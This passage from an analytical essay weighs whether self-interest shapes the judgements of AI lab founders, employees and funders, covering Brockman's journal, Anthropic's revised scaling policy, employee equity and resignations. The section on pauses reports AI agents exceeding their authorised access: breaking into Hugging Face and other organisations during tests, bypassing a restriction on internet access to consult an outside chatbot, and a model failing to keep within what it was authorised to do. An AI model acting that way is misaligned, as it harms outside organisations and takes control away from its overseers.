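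### Replies on the founders' behalf

Defenders of safety-motivated labs can object that motives are a distraction, because people can judge the argument on its merits. This is right for premises that outsiders can check, such as the second. But the fifth rests largely on guesses about what other companies would have done, so the founder's reliability still matters there.

Anthropic's founders also left secure jobs at OpenAI, a leading lab, to start a company with no product. They could not have known in 2021 that it would make them billionaires, so they were probably not looking for a steady income. But entrepreneurs with no interest in AI safety often take the same risk. And as with the founder who gives away his shares, a financial sacrifice doesn't rule out a wish for control, which they had lacked at OpenAI.

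A better reply is that the world might be more dangerous without the careful lab. Suppose three companies build frontier models, and only one is careful. If it closed, most of its staff, customers and computing power might go to the other two. AI would then progress almost as fast, but with less care. This reply doesn't depend on anyone's motives, though it assumes that the lab really is more careful than the others.

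The argument is also stronger for keeping a lab open than for founding one. Before the lab exists, it has no staff or customers for competitors to inherit, and its founders could still do something else. Someone could consistently think that founding the lab was a mistake and that closing it would be too. The company also has alternatives to closing. Before training each new model, it can consider staying somewhat behind the frontier, or selling less and studying more.

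A lab can give this reply at any time, however badly things are going, so a company that takes it seriously should decide in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic went some way towards this in its 2023 essay, writing that it should always act as though it may be in the pessimistic scenario unless it has enough evidence that it is not. It also warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Without a more precise test, the people with most to lose from stopping would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

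Abstaining can be convenient too. A professor who decides that nobody should build frontier models keeps her job, avoids years of exhausting work and can't be blamed if a lab causes a disaster. But abstaining has a serious downside if a careful lab would have prevented that disaster. As with the founder, it matters whether she compared the options or stopped when she reached the one that suited her.

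### Which premises the critique weakens

The convergence critique reduces the weight of the founder's word, so it does most damage to the premises that depend on her word.

The critique hardly affects the second premise, because whether a safety method works on a small model is a technical question that researchers who own no shares in the company can answer. It also leaves most of the third premise intact, since anyone can see that training frontier models costs a great deal. It does weaken the further claim that the company can take the money without changing its decisions. Founders are poor judges of that for the same reason that people in the lawsuit experiments were poor judges of their own cases.

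The first premise holds up to the extent that it rests on outside evidence, such as the number of companies at the frontier and how quickly they catch up with each other. The critique weakens the founder's claim that coordination is hopeless, since successful coordination would require her to give up her company. But someone with no stake in an AI company might reach the same conclusion from the state of international politics.

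The founder's self-interest casts the most doubt on the fourth and fifth premises. She needs to believe that she will use influence well, that competitors will follow her good example, and that they won't speed up much because of her. Earlier founders believed similar things about themselves, and later founders thought some of them had been wrong. If her own confidence is the main support for these premises, it should barely raise an outsider's confidence in them. The argument could still succeed, but it would need evidence that her company had improved its competitors' behavior, and that this improvement outweighed the effect of speeding them up.

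## What the record of OpenAI and Anthropic shows about motive

A founder's statements are weak evidence on the questions where she has most to gain, so outsiders may learn more from what founders wrote in private and what their companies did. But anyone who already suspects greed can find it in almost any document. A fairer test is to compare how likely the document or decision would have been if self-interest had decided the matter with how likely it would have been if it had not. Self-interest decided the matter if the people involved would have concluded something else without the gain.

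### Greg Brockman's journal

Some of the most revealing documents about OpenAI became public because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued two of the others, chief executive Sam Altman and his deputy Greg Brockman. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Musk put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Altman and Brockman of plotting to switch it to a for-profit company to enrich themselves. They denied it and called him "a frustrated commercial competitor", according to New India Abroad's *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial*.

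Brockman asked in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed the case to go to trial in January 2026, she cited a 2017 entry. According to Newsday, Brockman wrote there that he and others had been thinking of switching to a for-profit, and that "making the money for us sounds great and all". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes a note from later that year: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and "it" was presumably an assurance that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

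Brockman testified about the journal at the trial in 2026, when his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, about 30 times the sum he had asked about. The journal is better evidence than the testimony because he wrote it at the time, apparently for himself. As a defendant, he had a strong reason to give an innocent reading of it, whether or not that reading was true.

The entries leave little doubt that Brockman wanted to be rich. It is much less clear whether that wish decided his view of the for-profit. Suppose a founder whose view was decided by money would write such a line 80% of the time, and a founder who would have backed the for-profit anyway would write it 40% of the time, since he too would almost certainly notice that he was about to become rich. On these figures, reading the line should raise someone's confidence that money decided Brockman's view from 50% to 67%.

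Even that may be too high, because the other side's lawyers chose which lines to quote. If a journal has 500 entries and its author thinks about money in only one entry in a hundred, the lawyers still have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one quotable line. Judging how preoccupied Brockman was with money would require knowing how often he wrote about it and what other reasons he gave for the change. The 2017 entry is more telling than a passing remark about wealth, because it connects the money with the decision. But a sentence ending in "sounds great and all" could easily lead into a reservation.

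The note about a lie is also hard to classify. Musk's lawyer said the ruling confirmed substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given Musk false assurances. The note does suggest that Brockman thought a switch within months was possible, but also that he worried about saying something untrue. A man who cared only about the money would have had less reason to record that worry.

### Why a mixed motive doesn't show which one decided

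Suppose a founder will back a for-profit if his reasons for it add up to at least ten points. If the company's need for capital supplies 12 points and his own gain supplies five, he would have backed it without the gain. If the need for capital supplies seven and his gain still supplies five, he needs both reasons, and it makes no sense to ask which was the real one. If the need for capital supplies two and his gain supplies 11, his gain would have been enough by itself. He could honestly write that he wanted a billion dollars in any of these cases, so that sentence alone doesn't show which one he was in.

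The need for capital is a serious innocent explanation, since a founder with no interest in money might also have concluded that donations couldn't pay for frontier models. It explains why OpenAI would sell shares to investors, and perhaps why it would offer them to engineers it hoped to hire, but not how large a share any particular founder should have. Records of how the founders settled that would be better evidence of motive than the journal, especially if they showed that someone proposed a smaller share for insiders and the others refused.

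Musk's conduct gives some support to the innocent explanation. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that the judge said there was evidence implying Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. If so, people on both sides of the later lawsuit found a for-profit attractive in 2017, when the founders were fighting over who would control OpenAI. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of them would have gained from the version he preferred, and they disagreed about who should be in charge, where their interests conflicted.

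Each side has also accused the other of acting from self-interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI. By then Musk had founded xAI, a rival that investors had valued at $230 billion. Both accusations could be true. Musk's interest in damaging a competitor makes his opinion of Brockman weak evidence, but it doesn't change what Brockman wrote in 2017.

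The trial didn't settle why the founders had wanted a for-profit. In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Neither made any finding about the founders' motives, so people who cite the verdict as proof of good motives are mistaken. The January ruling that sent the case to trial doesn't prove bad motives either, because a judge who sends a case to trial decides only that the evidence leaves something to argue about.

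A company's decision also depends on more than one person. Even if Brockman held his view because of money, his colleagues might have made the change without him. The journal is therefore better evidence of Brockman's motives than of OpenAI's.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model crossed certain thresholds of ability, the company had to have stricter protections in place or stop. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to stop. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

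Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also couldn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the protections required at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

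All three reasons can be checked without trusting the company, and the third looks strong. But the change was also convenient for the company, and a company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise would give the same reasons if they were available. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, summarises the company's worry that if it slowed down while others didn't, less responsible companies would take the lead. This worry restates the fifth premise of the argument for building frontier models, and it rests on the same guesses about competitors.

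Anthropic says it rejected the option of defining the higher levels of protection so loosely that it could easily comply, because it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. That counts somewhat in its favour. Dropping the pledge openly brought immediate criticism, and a company that cared only about its image and its freedom would have been tempted to keep the pledge and quietly make it meaningless.

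### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He writes that a voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal, and that METR's original proposal included an escape clause for companies whose competitors raced ahead. He hoped the policies would push companies to work harder on safety and give governments something to build on.

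He thinks the policy partly worked. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons, which required many busy teams to co-operate, and he doubts that this would have happened without the policy. That target was ambitious but achievable, unlike the next ones. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the models from state-backed hackers by then without something like a pause, possibly lasting years.

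His most interesting argument is that the old policy gave the staff who assessed danger an incentive to find none. If they concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, they could have forced Anthropic to stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

This is a good diagnosis, and a company insider had little to gain by publishing it. A company can address the problem by removing the penalty for finding danger, or by having someone who doesn't suffer the penalty judge the danger. Version 3.0 mainly does the first. It requires regular reports on the risks of the company's models, but doesn't require outside reviewers to examine them until models are far more capable. Karnofsky explains that few suitable reviewers exist, that the company is already running trials of outside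 review, and that the requirement should ideally apply somewhat earlier. Until it applies, the company's own staff will judge the risk. They will feel less pressure than before because a bad report no longer forces a pause, but the company could still lose customers over one.

He also argues that Anthropic shouldn't pause alone as a warning to the world, because people would see it as a false alarm and competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that whoever leads a race is in the best position to propose a draw. That last argument deserves suspicion, because it would justify staying in the lead however dangerous the race becomes. But he doesn't rule out a pause, and says he has a private document on the circumstances that would call for one. Publishing it would restrict the company much less than a binding promise, and would let outsiders check its later decisions against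 it.

### Was it a promise?

The dispute that followed was partly about what Anthropic had promised. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some told him to rely on it instead of vaguer assurances that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He regards the change as a broken promise. Karnofsky replies that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that he had expected major changes to a new kind of document. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself.

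Evan Hubinger, one of the employees Habryka quoted, said in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been answering a narrower complaint, that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He argued that it did, and that whether the company might later change the policy was a separate matter. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them all.

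Habryka's comparison is persuasive about the promise but is weaker evidence of motive, since people break promises for good reasons as well as bad ones. His other objection is more useful here. He says he had long told Anthropic's staff that no company could protect its models against state hackers without drastic measures, and that they dismissed him. If he is right, the company didn't need two and a half years to discover the problem. It believed in a demanding promise while the promise required little of it and helped it recruit and reassure people, then found the flaws as it began to see how much keeping the promise would require.

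Self-interest would produce that sequence, but so would honest overconfidence, since people often underestimate a distant problem until they begin work on it. Karnofsky says he started pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before the company first activated its stricter safeguards. A document from that time giving his reasons would help show that he wasn't responding to an imminent threshold.

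Habryka's objection also helps the company in one respect, because he has no shares to protect and agreed that it couldn't have met the old standards. The case for changing the policy in some way therefore doesn't depend on insiders' judgement, though the choice of change still does. Anthropic could have kept a pledge to pause if its main competitors also paused, or lowered the security standard and kept the pledge for other dangers. Karnofsky does discuss conditions tied to competitors, but he thinks the company couldn't apply them because it can't see what protections other companies have. Discussing them counts in his favour if we expect a biased case to skip awkward alternatives.

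One reader was astonished that people had written at length about the decision without mentioning the money that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to gain from Anthropic's IPO. The complaint about disclosure was fair, but it didn't help readers judge which alternative was best.

The new policy has proved easier to revise. The first version lasted 13 months, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Karnofsky wanted frequent revision, and it could mean the company is learning faster. It also gives outsiders more changes to examine, and they can record whether each one made the company's obligations stricter or looser.

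### Samin's charge and the counting problem

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, had tried something like this in November 2025, three months before version 3.0. He argued that the company was untrustworthy and that its leaders' changes of mind kept favouring it. According to him, Anthropic removed an early commitment to plan its finances around a possible pause without announcing the change. A week before releasing a more capable model in May 2025, it narrowed the protection it required against theft by its own employees. He also accused it of trying to weaken a Californian safety bill and of asking departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it or mentioning the agreements. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was removing such terms and would not enforce them.

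Samin's central argument is that if the leaders were honestly learning, their changes of view should look like a random walk, moving in either direction. The argument has some merit, because someone who can foresee that she will relax a rule as she learns more should relax it now.

However, the argument depends on having the full list of changes. Suppose an honest company's changes are as likely to add obligations as to remove them, while a self-interested company's changes remove them 80% of the time. Six changes that all removed obligations would be about 17 times as likely to come from a self-interested company. But if a critic picked those six from a list of 12, and the other six all added obligations, the full list would be about 15 times as likely to come from an honest company.

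Anthropic has added obligations too, including the risk reports. Counting the changes doesn't show how much each one matters, since one abandoned pledge to pause might outweigh a dozen new reports. The changes also share causes. If the company expected governments to regulate and they didn't, that alone could explain several retreats. Someone with no stake in the company could make the count more convincing by listing every change and asking people who didn't know the author to rate each one's importance.

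One of Samin's critics, who said that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, recommended using the post as a collection of links and ignoring most of the story around them. He thought Samin was trying to lower trust in Anthropic, not to work out what was happening there. He argued that leaders sometimes need to change their minds and that "untrustworthy" means little without a comparison with other AI companies or people in general. His shares in OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, gave him no obvious reason to defend Anthropic.

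Another reader doubted that the leaders could be deliberately deceiving their staff, since so many of them had left OpenAI in protest at its conduct. The reader thought it more plausible that well-meaning leaders had biased beliefs about what served the mission and reported things selectively without feeling dishonest. Samin said this was closer to his view than a summary in which the leaders were either loyal or deceptive. The two largely agreed that motivated reasoning was the failure to look for, but differed on how much of it the record showed.

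### Pauses and a shelved release

A company's sacrifices might seem better evidence of its motives than its explanations. Defending the new policy, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. Within six months, OpenAI had suspended some of its training without waiting for its competitors.

The suspension followed an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post at the end of August, the company said it had stopped outside hacking evaluations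 and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Even a company that cared only about profit would have had reason to pause in OpenAI's position. Its agents had attacked another business, and carrying on unchanged would have invited lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. If such a company would pause 80% of the time, and one that cared deeply about safety would pause 95% of the time, the August pause would raise the probability that safety was the deciding motive from 50% to only 54%. Anthropic's pause is about equally weak evidence, because it also came after break-ins and the company's reputation for care helps it sell its products.

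OpenAI's September pause went further. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had bypassed a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

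Consulting a chatbot did little harm in itself, and the pause had no fixed end, so the decision looks like a bigger sacrifice than the one in August. But liability was probably also a bigger concern by then. After one serious break-in, a company will find it harder to argue that a second was unforeseeable. Because government websites were involved, the company also risked angering people who could regulate it.

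The shelved release is somewhat better evidence. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI found the fault before any customer did, and could have released the model with a warning or with fewer features. Suppose a profit-seeking company would shelve such a model half the time and a safety-minded one 90% of the time. The decision would then raise the probability that OpenAI is safety-minded from 50% to 64%.

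The estimate for the profit-seeking company could easily be too low. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and if the model had attacked someone, OpenAI would have had to explain why it released a product that had failed its own tests. In this case a careful company and a profit-seeking one have much the same reasons to wait. Amodei's public call in September for the industry to slow down was even easier to make, since it required little of Anthropic unless other companies agreed.

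A company's sacrifice is the strongest evidence of its motive when the danger would fall on outsiders, only the company knows about the danger, and no law or customer would punish it for going ahead. The nearest example in either company's record may be Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back the first version of Claude. No incident had forced the decision, and the delay gave OpenAI the chance to release ChatGPT first. But Anthropic was a small company without an established product, and few people knew how popular chatbots would become, so it may not have known how much it was giving up.

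## Employees who choose to join or stay at AI companies

A company's decision mixes the motives of many people, but an employee decides for herself whether to join and whether to stay. When she considers an offer, she may want the money, status and interesting work, but she doesn't have them yet and can still compare the job with others. Two years later she may own shares, work with most of her friends and have defended the company in public. She will also know the company far better, so it is hard to tell whether her good opinion of it rests on what she has learned or on what she would lose by changing her mind.

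### How vesting makes doubt expensive

Suppose a company grants a new engineer $4.8 million in shares, which vest at $100,000 a month over four years, except that she receives the first $600,000 all at once after six months. If she starts to doubt the company at the end of her fifth month, she gains $600,000 by waiting one more month to resign, compared with $100,000 if her doubts start at the end of her seventh.

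Companies usually fix the number of shares in a grant, not their value. If the shares an employee receives each month were worth $100,000 when she joined, and the share price rises tenfold in her first year, each further month she stays is worth $1 million to her. The more the company succeeds, the more money she gives up by leaving over her doubts, even if its success is what worries her.

Once an employee's shares have vested, she keeps them whether or not she leaves, so they no longer reward her for staying. But they lose value if the company pauses training or a government restricts it. She may therefore feel free to resign and still be reluctant to believe that the company should stop.

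### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his decision to join Anthropic in unusual detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about how advanced AI might escape human control. At Anthropic he would help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. He thought this work could matter a great deal and suited him well, and he wanted to see first-hand the pressures he had written about from a distance. He wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he thought it was plausible enough to try, which is a much easier claim to defend.

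He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He also thought he could be right to work there even if it did more harm, provided his own work did good. He gave advanced AI at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future and wrote that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any company try yet. He was wary of arguments for joining that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

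Carlsmith expected the job to put pressure on his judgement. He worried that the company might be an echo chamber, and that a large salary and equity might make him less willing to harm its commercial prospects. He planned to stay in touch with people who held other views, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value.

A commenter asked Carlsmith why he would take equity at all, when he might have to say that further training of Claude was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it, but said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He mentioned what he could donate, along with freedom, security, helping his family and perhaps raising children, and acknowledged that some of these reasons weren't altruistic. He said he would accept the shares if he stayed long enough for them to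 vest, and might give them up later. He noted that he would have a conflict even before they vested, because he would gain by staying.

The weakness of this plan is that he will decide whether to give up his shares after the job has had time to influence him. If the shares rise in value, giving them up will also cost him more each year. He could have said in advance which role or event would make him give them up.

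One Anthropic employee replied that his own equity barely affected his decisions. He had pledged half of it to charity, and he didn't notice his shares influencing him when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. He thought friends and colleagues distorted people's views far more than equity did, and that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco mattered at least ten times as much. Another commenter objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

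He may be right about friends and colleagues. Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in 2022 and resigned about eight months later, before any of his equity had vested. According to NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*, he hadn't thought about the equity. He had felt that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any arguments about it and concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. His colleagues may have been right, but a newcomer who is one of the few doubters among clever believers will lose most arguments either way. Vendrov reconstructed much of this from memory and warns against treating it as a description of the whole company.

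If colleagues influence an employee more than equity does, the employee has reason to guard against both. A company can remove the influence of equity fairly easily by paying its safety staff the same total in cash, an option Carlsmith discusses. Staff would still want to keep their salaries, but they would not lose money each time they recommended a delay. Cutting their total pay instead might push able researchers into work on making models more capable.

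### What a reader should infer from his candour

Carlsmith's candour is good evidence that he means what he says, because someone who only wanted to flatter his new employer would not write that it might help to cause human extinction. But employees can evidently say such things and hold senior posts at Anthropic, so this kind of candour seems to carry little professional risk there. Carlsmith showed the post to the company's communications staff before publishing it. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

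Candour is also weak evidence of whether someone's views will later drift, because people can't report an influence that hasn't happened yet. Suppose half of the people in Carlsmith's position would drift towards the company's views for bad reasons. If 60% of those who would drift first wrote a candid account, and 70% of the others did, reading one should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of drift only from 50% to 46%.

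Carlsmith's account is more useful as a dated record of what he believed before he started work. The mock lawsuit experiments suggest that it helps to judge a case before taking a side. Carlsmith makes a similar point in his own favour, noting that he had formed and published many of his main views on AI before he joined a company.

He would not promise to keep them, though, or commit to "learning nothing that moves my worldview closer to that of other staff". This is reasonable, because such a promise would have required him to ignore good evidence. But if he is much less worried about AI in two years, outsiders won't know whether he learned something or absorbed his colleagues' opinions. He could help them by naming the evidence that changed his mind, so that people with no stake could see whether it changed theirs. Some of that evidence may be confidential, and outsiders should discount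 it if so.

He did give one condition that he can check himself. If he can't do the public writing he wants to do, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely about AI.

### Joe Rogero's case for always declining

Joe Rogero, who writes about AI safety, says no to every software engineer who asks him whether to work at a frontier lab. He argues that the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that none of them is on track to make superhuman AI safe. He objects even to joining only to work on safety, because he thinks most safety work at the labs either helps the next product or gives the company an excuse to carry on.

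Rogero then responds to the usual reasons for joining. Someone who hopes to raise the alarm from inside must become senior enough to see the danger, will probably get only one chance, and may wait for an unmistakable sign that never comes. Someone who hopes to steer the company must gain influence without adopting its outlook, push against its commercial incentives, and then survive the backlash. Someone who wants experience could probably get it elsewhere, because anyone the labs would hire is already good enough to do useful research. He suggests that such people work in policy or at independent safety organisations instead.

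Rogero thinks one more safety researcher would make little difference to safety at a lab, yet he expects helping with capabilities research to be among the most serious mistakes a person can make. He explains the difference by arguing that the company puts far more effort into capability than into safety, and will use whatever it can from an employee's work to make models more powerful. Carlsmith accepts a version of this argument, since he expects a typical employee to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing. They disagree about how often a particular job is an exception.

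A rule of always declining jobs at AI companies protects people from their own excuses, because almost anyone who wants such a job can find a reason why her case is different, and the rule means she never has to judge that reason. But the rule also excludes any real exceptions. Carlsmith's job may be one, because the values that Anthropic trains into Claude are hard to influence from outside the company.

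The rule could also change who works at the labs. Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* makes a case similar to Rogero's. One reader replied that if people who worry about AI refuse these jobs, others will do the work almost as well, and the company's shared beliefs will become less cautious. This is a serious drawback if worried employees keep their views while working there. But if they come to think like their colleagues, the company gains their skill and reputation and stays almost as confident as before.

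### Did the company change them or choose them?

Ben West and calebp disagreed in the comments on Rowe's post, partly about whether AI companies change people or attract those already inclined to do such work. West gave Greg Brockman and the founders of the AI company Mechanize as examples of people predisposed to their choices. Marcus Abramovitch suggested a larger group, people who had gone through safety training programmes and then joined Anthropic to work on pre-training, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities. West knew only a handful of them, but they also seemed predisposed. One person told him they had mainly learned from a safety fellowship that they didn't worry about extinction the way the other participants did.

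calebp had warned that corrupted people would still seem thoughtful, and West's anecdote doesn't rule that out, because a person whose views have changed may remember having held them all along. An application essay for the fellowship would be better evidence than a later conversation.

Surveys of a company's staff could also mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 new employees think the company does good, 20 doubt it, and nobody changes their mind. If half of the remaining doubters and 5% of the remaining believers leave each year, about 94% of the employees left after two years will be believers. The company will seem to have changed the doubters' minds, when in fact most of them have left. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to survey the same people before they accept the job, after a year or two, and after they leave.

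Tracking employees' opinions over time would show whether they change, but not whether money, colleagues or evidence changed them. A sudden rise in the share price might help to isolate the effect of money. Engineers hired just before the rise will hold far more valuable grants than those hired just after, although the two groups probably had similar opinions on arrival and saw similar evidence. If the richer group becomes more favourable to the company than the other group, the equity is a likely cause. If both groups' opinions change in the same way, colleagues or evidence are more likely causes.

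Employees can also pick up a financially motivated bias from their colleagues. One person considering a job at Anthropic predicted that if his views came to resemble the company's, the cause would mostly be selection and honest discussion. A reader replied that if his colleagues' interests had shaped their opinions, he could adopt those opinions by talking with them, even if he didn't care about money himself.

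So far the public evidence is mostly testimony, and some of it supports both explanations. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he joined Anthropic in October 2024 largely because he already believed that people who understood the dangers of AI should be the ones to develop it, which is an example of selection. He left after almost two years, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. He then had hundreds of conversations with people outside it and was surprised by how much further his views moved. This suggests that working there had kept his views from changing as much, though his new acquaintances may have influenced him just as his colleagues had.

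In Zarkesh's explanation, an employee who thinks her company is kinder than its rivals has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes each compromise on safety easier to justify. Someone with no shares could reason this way too. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team until early 2026, described something similar when he left. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the organisation constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen in himself how hard it was to act on his values.

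### What it costs to leave

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public, so he kept the equity. But he had expected to lose it when he refused, which shows how strongly he felt.

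Jacob Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure because nobody has published the size of his share grant. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and waiting that long would have paid unusually well. He says the money barely figured in his decision, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He probably also had fewer ties to his colleagues than someone who had stayed for years.

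His OpenAI shares gave him a reason to criticise Anthropic, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and the industry-wide slowdown he wanted would probably have reduced the value of his shares. In November 2026 the political scientist Robert Reich asked him at Stanford why he hadn't given them up. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he answered "I like money, bro" and agreed that it was "blood money". A few days later he pledged to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). His first answer embarrassed him, but it also means that when he gave his public warning in September, he expected to lose money if people listened.

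Employees can also dissent without resigning, as the staff who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* did in July 2026. An employee who signs such a letter may annoy her managers, although the risk to her shrinks as more colleagues sign. She keeps her salary, and her shares continue to vest. If she asks for a slowdown that binds every company, her employer need not fall behind. Her signature is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than a resignation. But because employees give up less by signing than by resigning, a long list of signatures may give a better idea of how many are worried.

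People who resign in protest are as much a selected group as people who join. They have to be more alarmed than their colleagues or better able to afford to quit, and newspapers rarely report on someone who leaves quietly for a better offer. If one employee in 500 would resign in alarm whatever the evidence, about ten would do so at a company with Anthropic's 5,300 staff. A journalist who interviewed all ten would hear a consistent and frightening story, but ten people who had stayed would tell a consistent and reassuring one.

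Coxon is somewhat more persuasive because he wasn't always looking for a reason to leave. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that his friends hadn't thought he was especially likely to leave for ethical reasons. One had tried to talk him out of pre-training work because it might be dangerous, but he had carried on. His departure is better evidence for that argument because he resisted it for years and then accepted it even though doing so meant a personal sacrifice.

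But Coxon's resignation is mainly evidence about the danger, and Hubinger agrees with him about that. They disagree about whether someone who sees the danger should work at the company. Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence on that question because he told Reich he wasn't sure he had been right to leave. He said he might have done more good by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back.

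## Funders and evaluators with ties to AI companies

People usually correct for a founder's or an employee's bias by asking someone with no stake in the company. In AI safety, that person often works for a nonprofit whose funders may own shares in an AI company or be related to someone who runs one.

Suppose a foundation gets its money from an investor who owns part of an AI lab. If the foundation funds a successful campaign to halt AI development, the investor loses money and the foundation may have less to give. The foundation's director may also have friends at the lab, and would rather tell them about a grant for safety research than about one to a group that wants to shut the lab down. If she once gave the lab a grant, she will want to believe that the grant did good. Her applicants know what she favours and have a reason to propose it, so she may hear her own opinions from people she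 considers independent.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder associated with effective altruism, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, not from the money. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy thought close involvement with a leading lab was one of its best ways to increase work on AI safety. It named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best candidates, relying largely on its technical advisers.

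At the end of the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy didn't say which advisers it had relied on, but if they included Amodei and Christiano, then OpenAI employees helped persuade it that OpenAI was one of the labs most worth joining.

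There is a good innocent explanation. Few people worried about advanced AI in 2017, and many of them knew each other. Open Philanthropy also consulted other labs and safety organisations, and it correctly judged that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important. Nobody could own shares in OpenAI at the time, so profit is an unlikely motive. But friendship and access could have influenced the decision. Open Philanthropy counted "informal relationships" between the two staffs as a reason to expect the partnership to go well.

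The grant also gave Karnofsky a stake in its outcome. Open Philanthropy planned to ask after three years whether OpenAI was a positive force for safety, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping to make it one. Karnofsky expected to visit OpenAI about once a week during those years, so the review would partly assess his own work.

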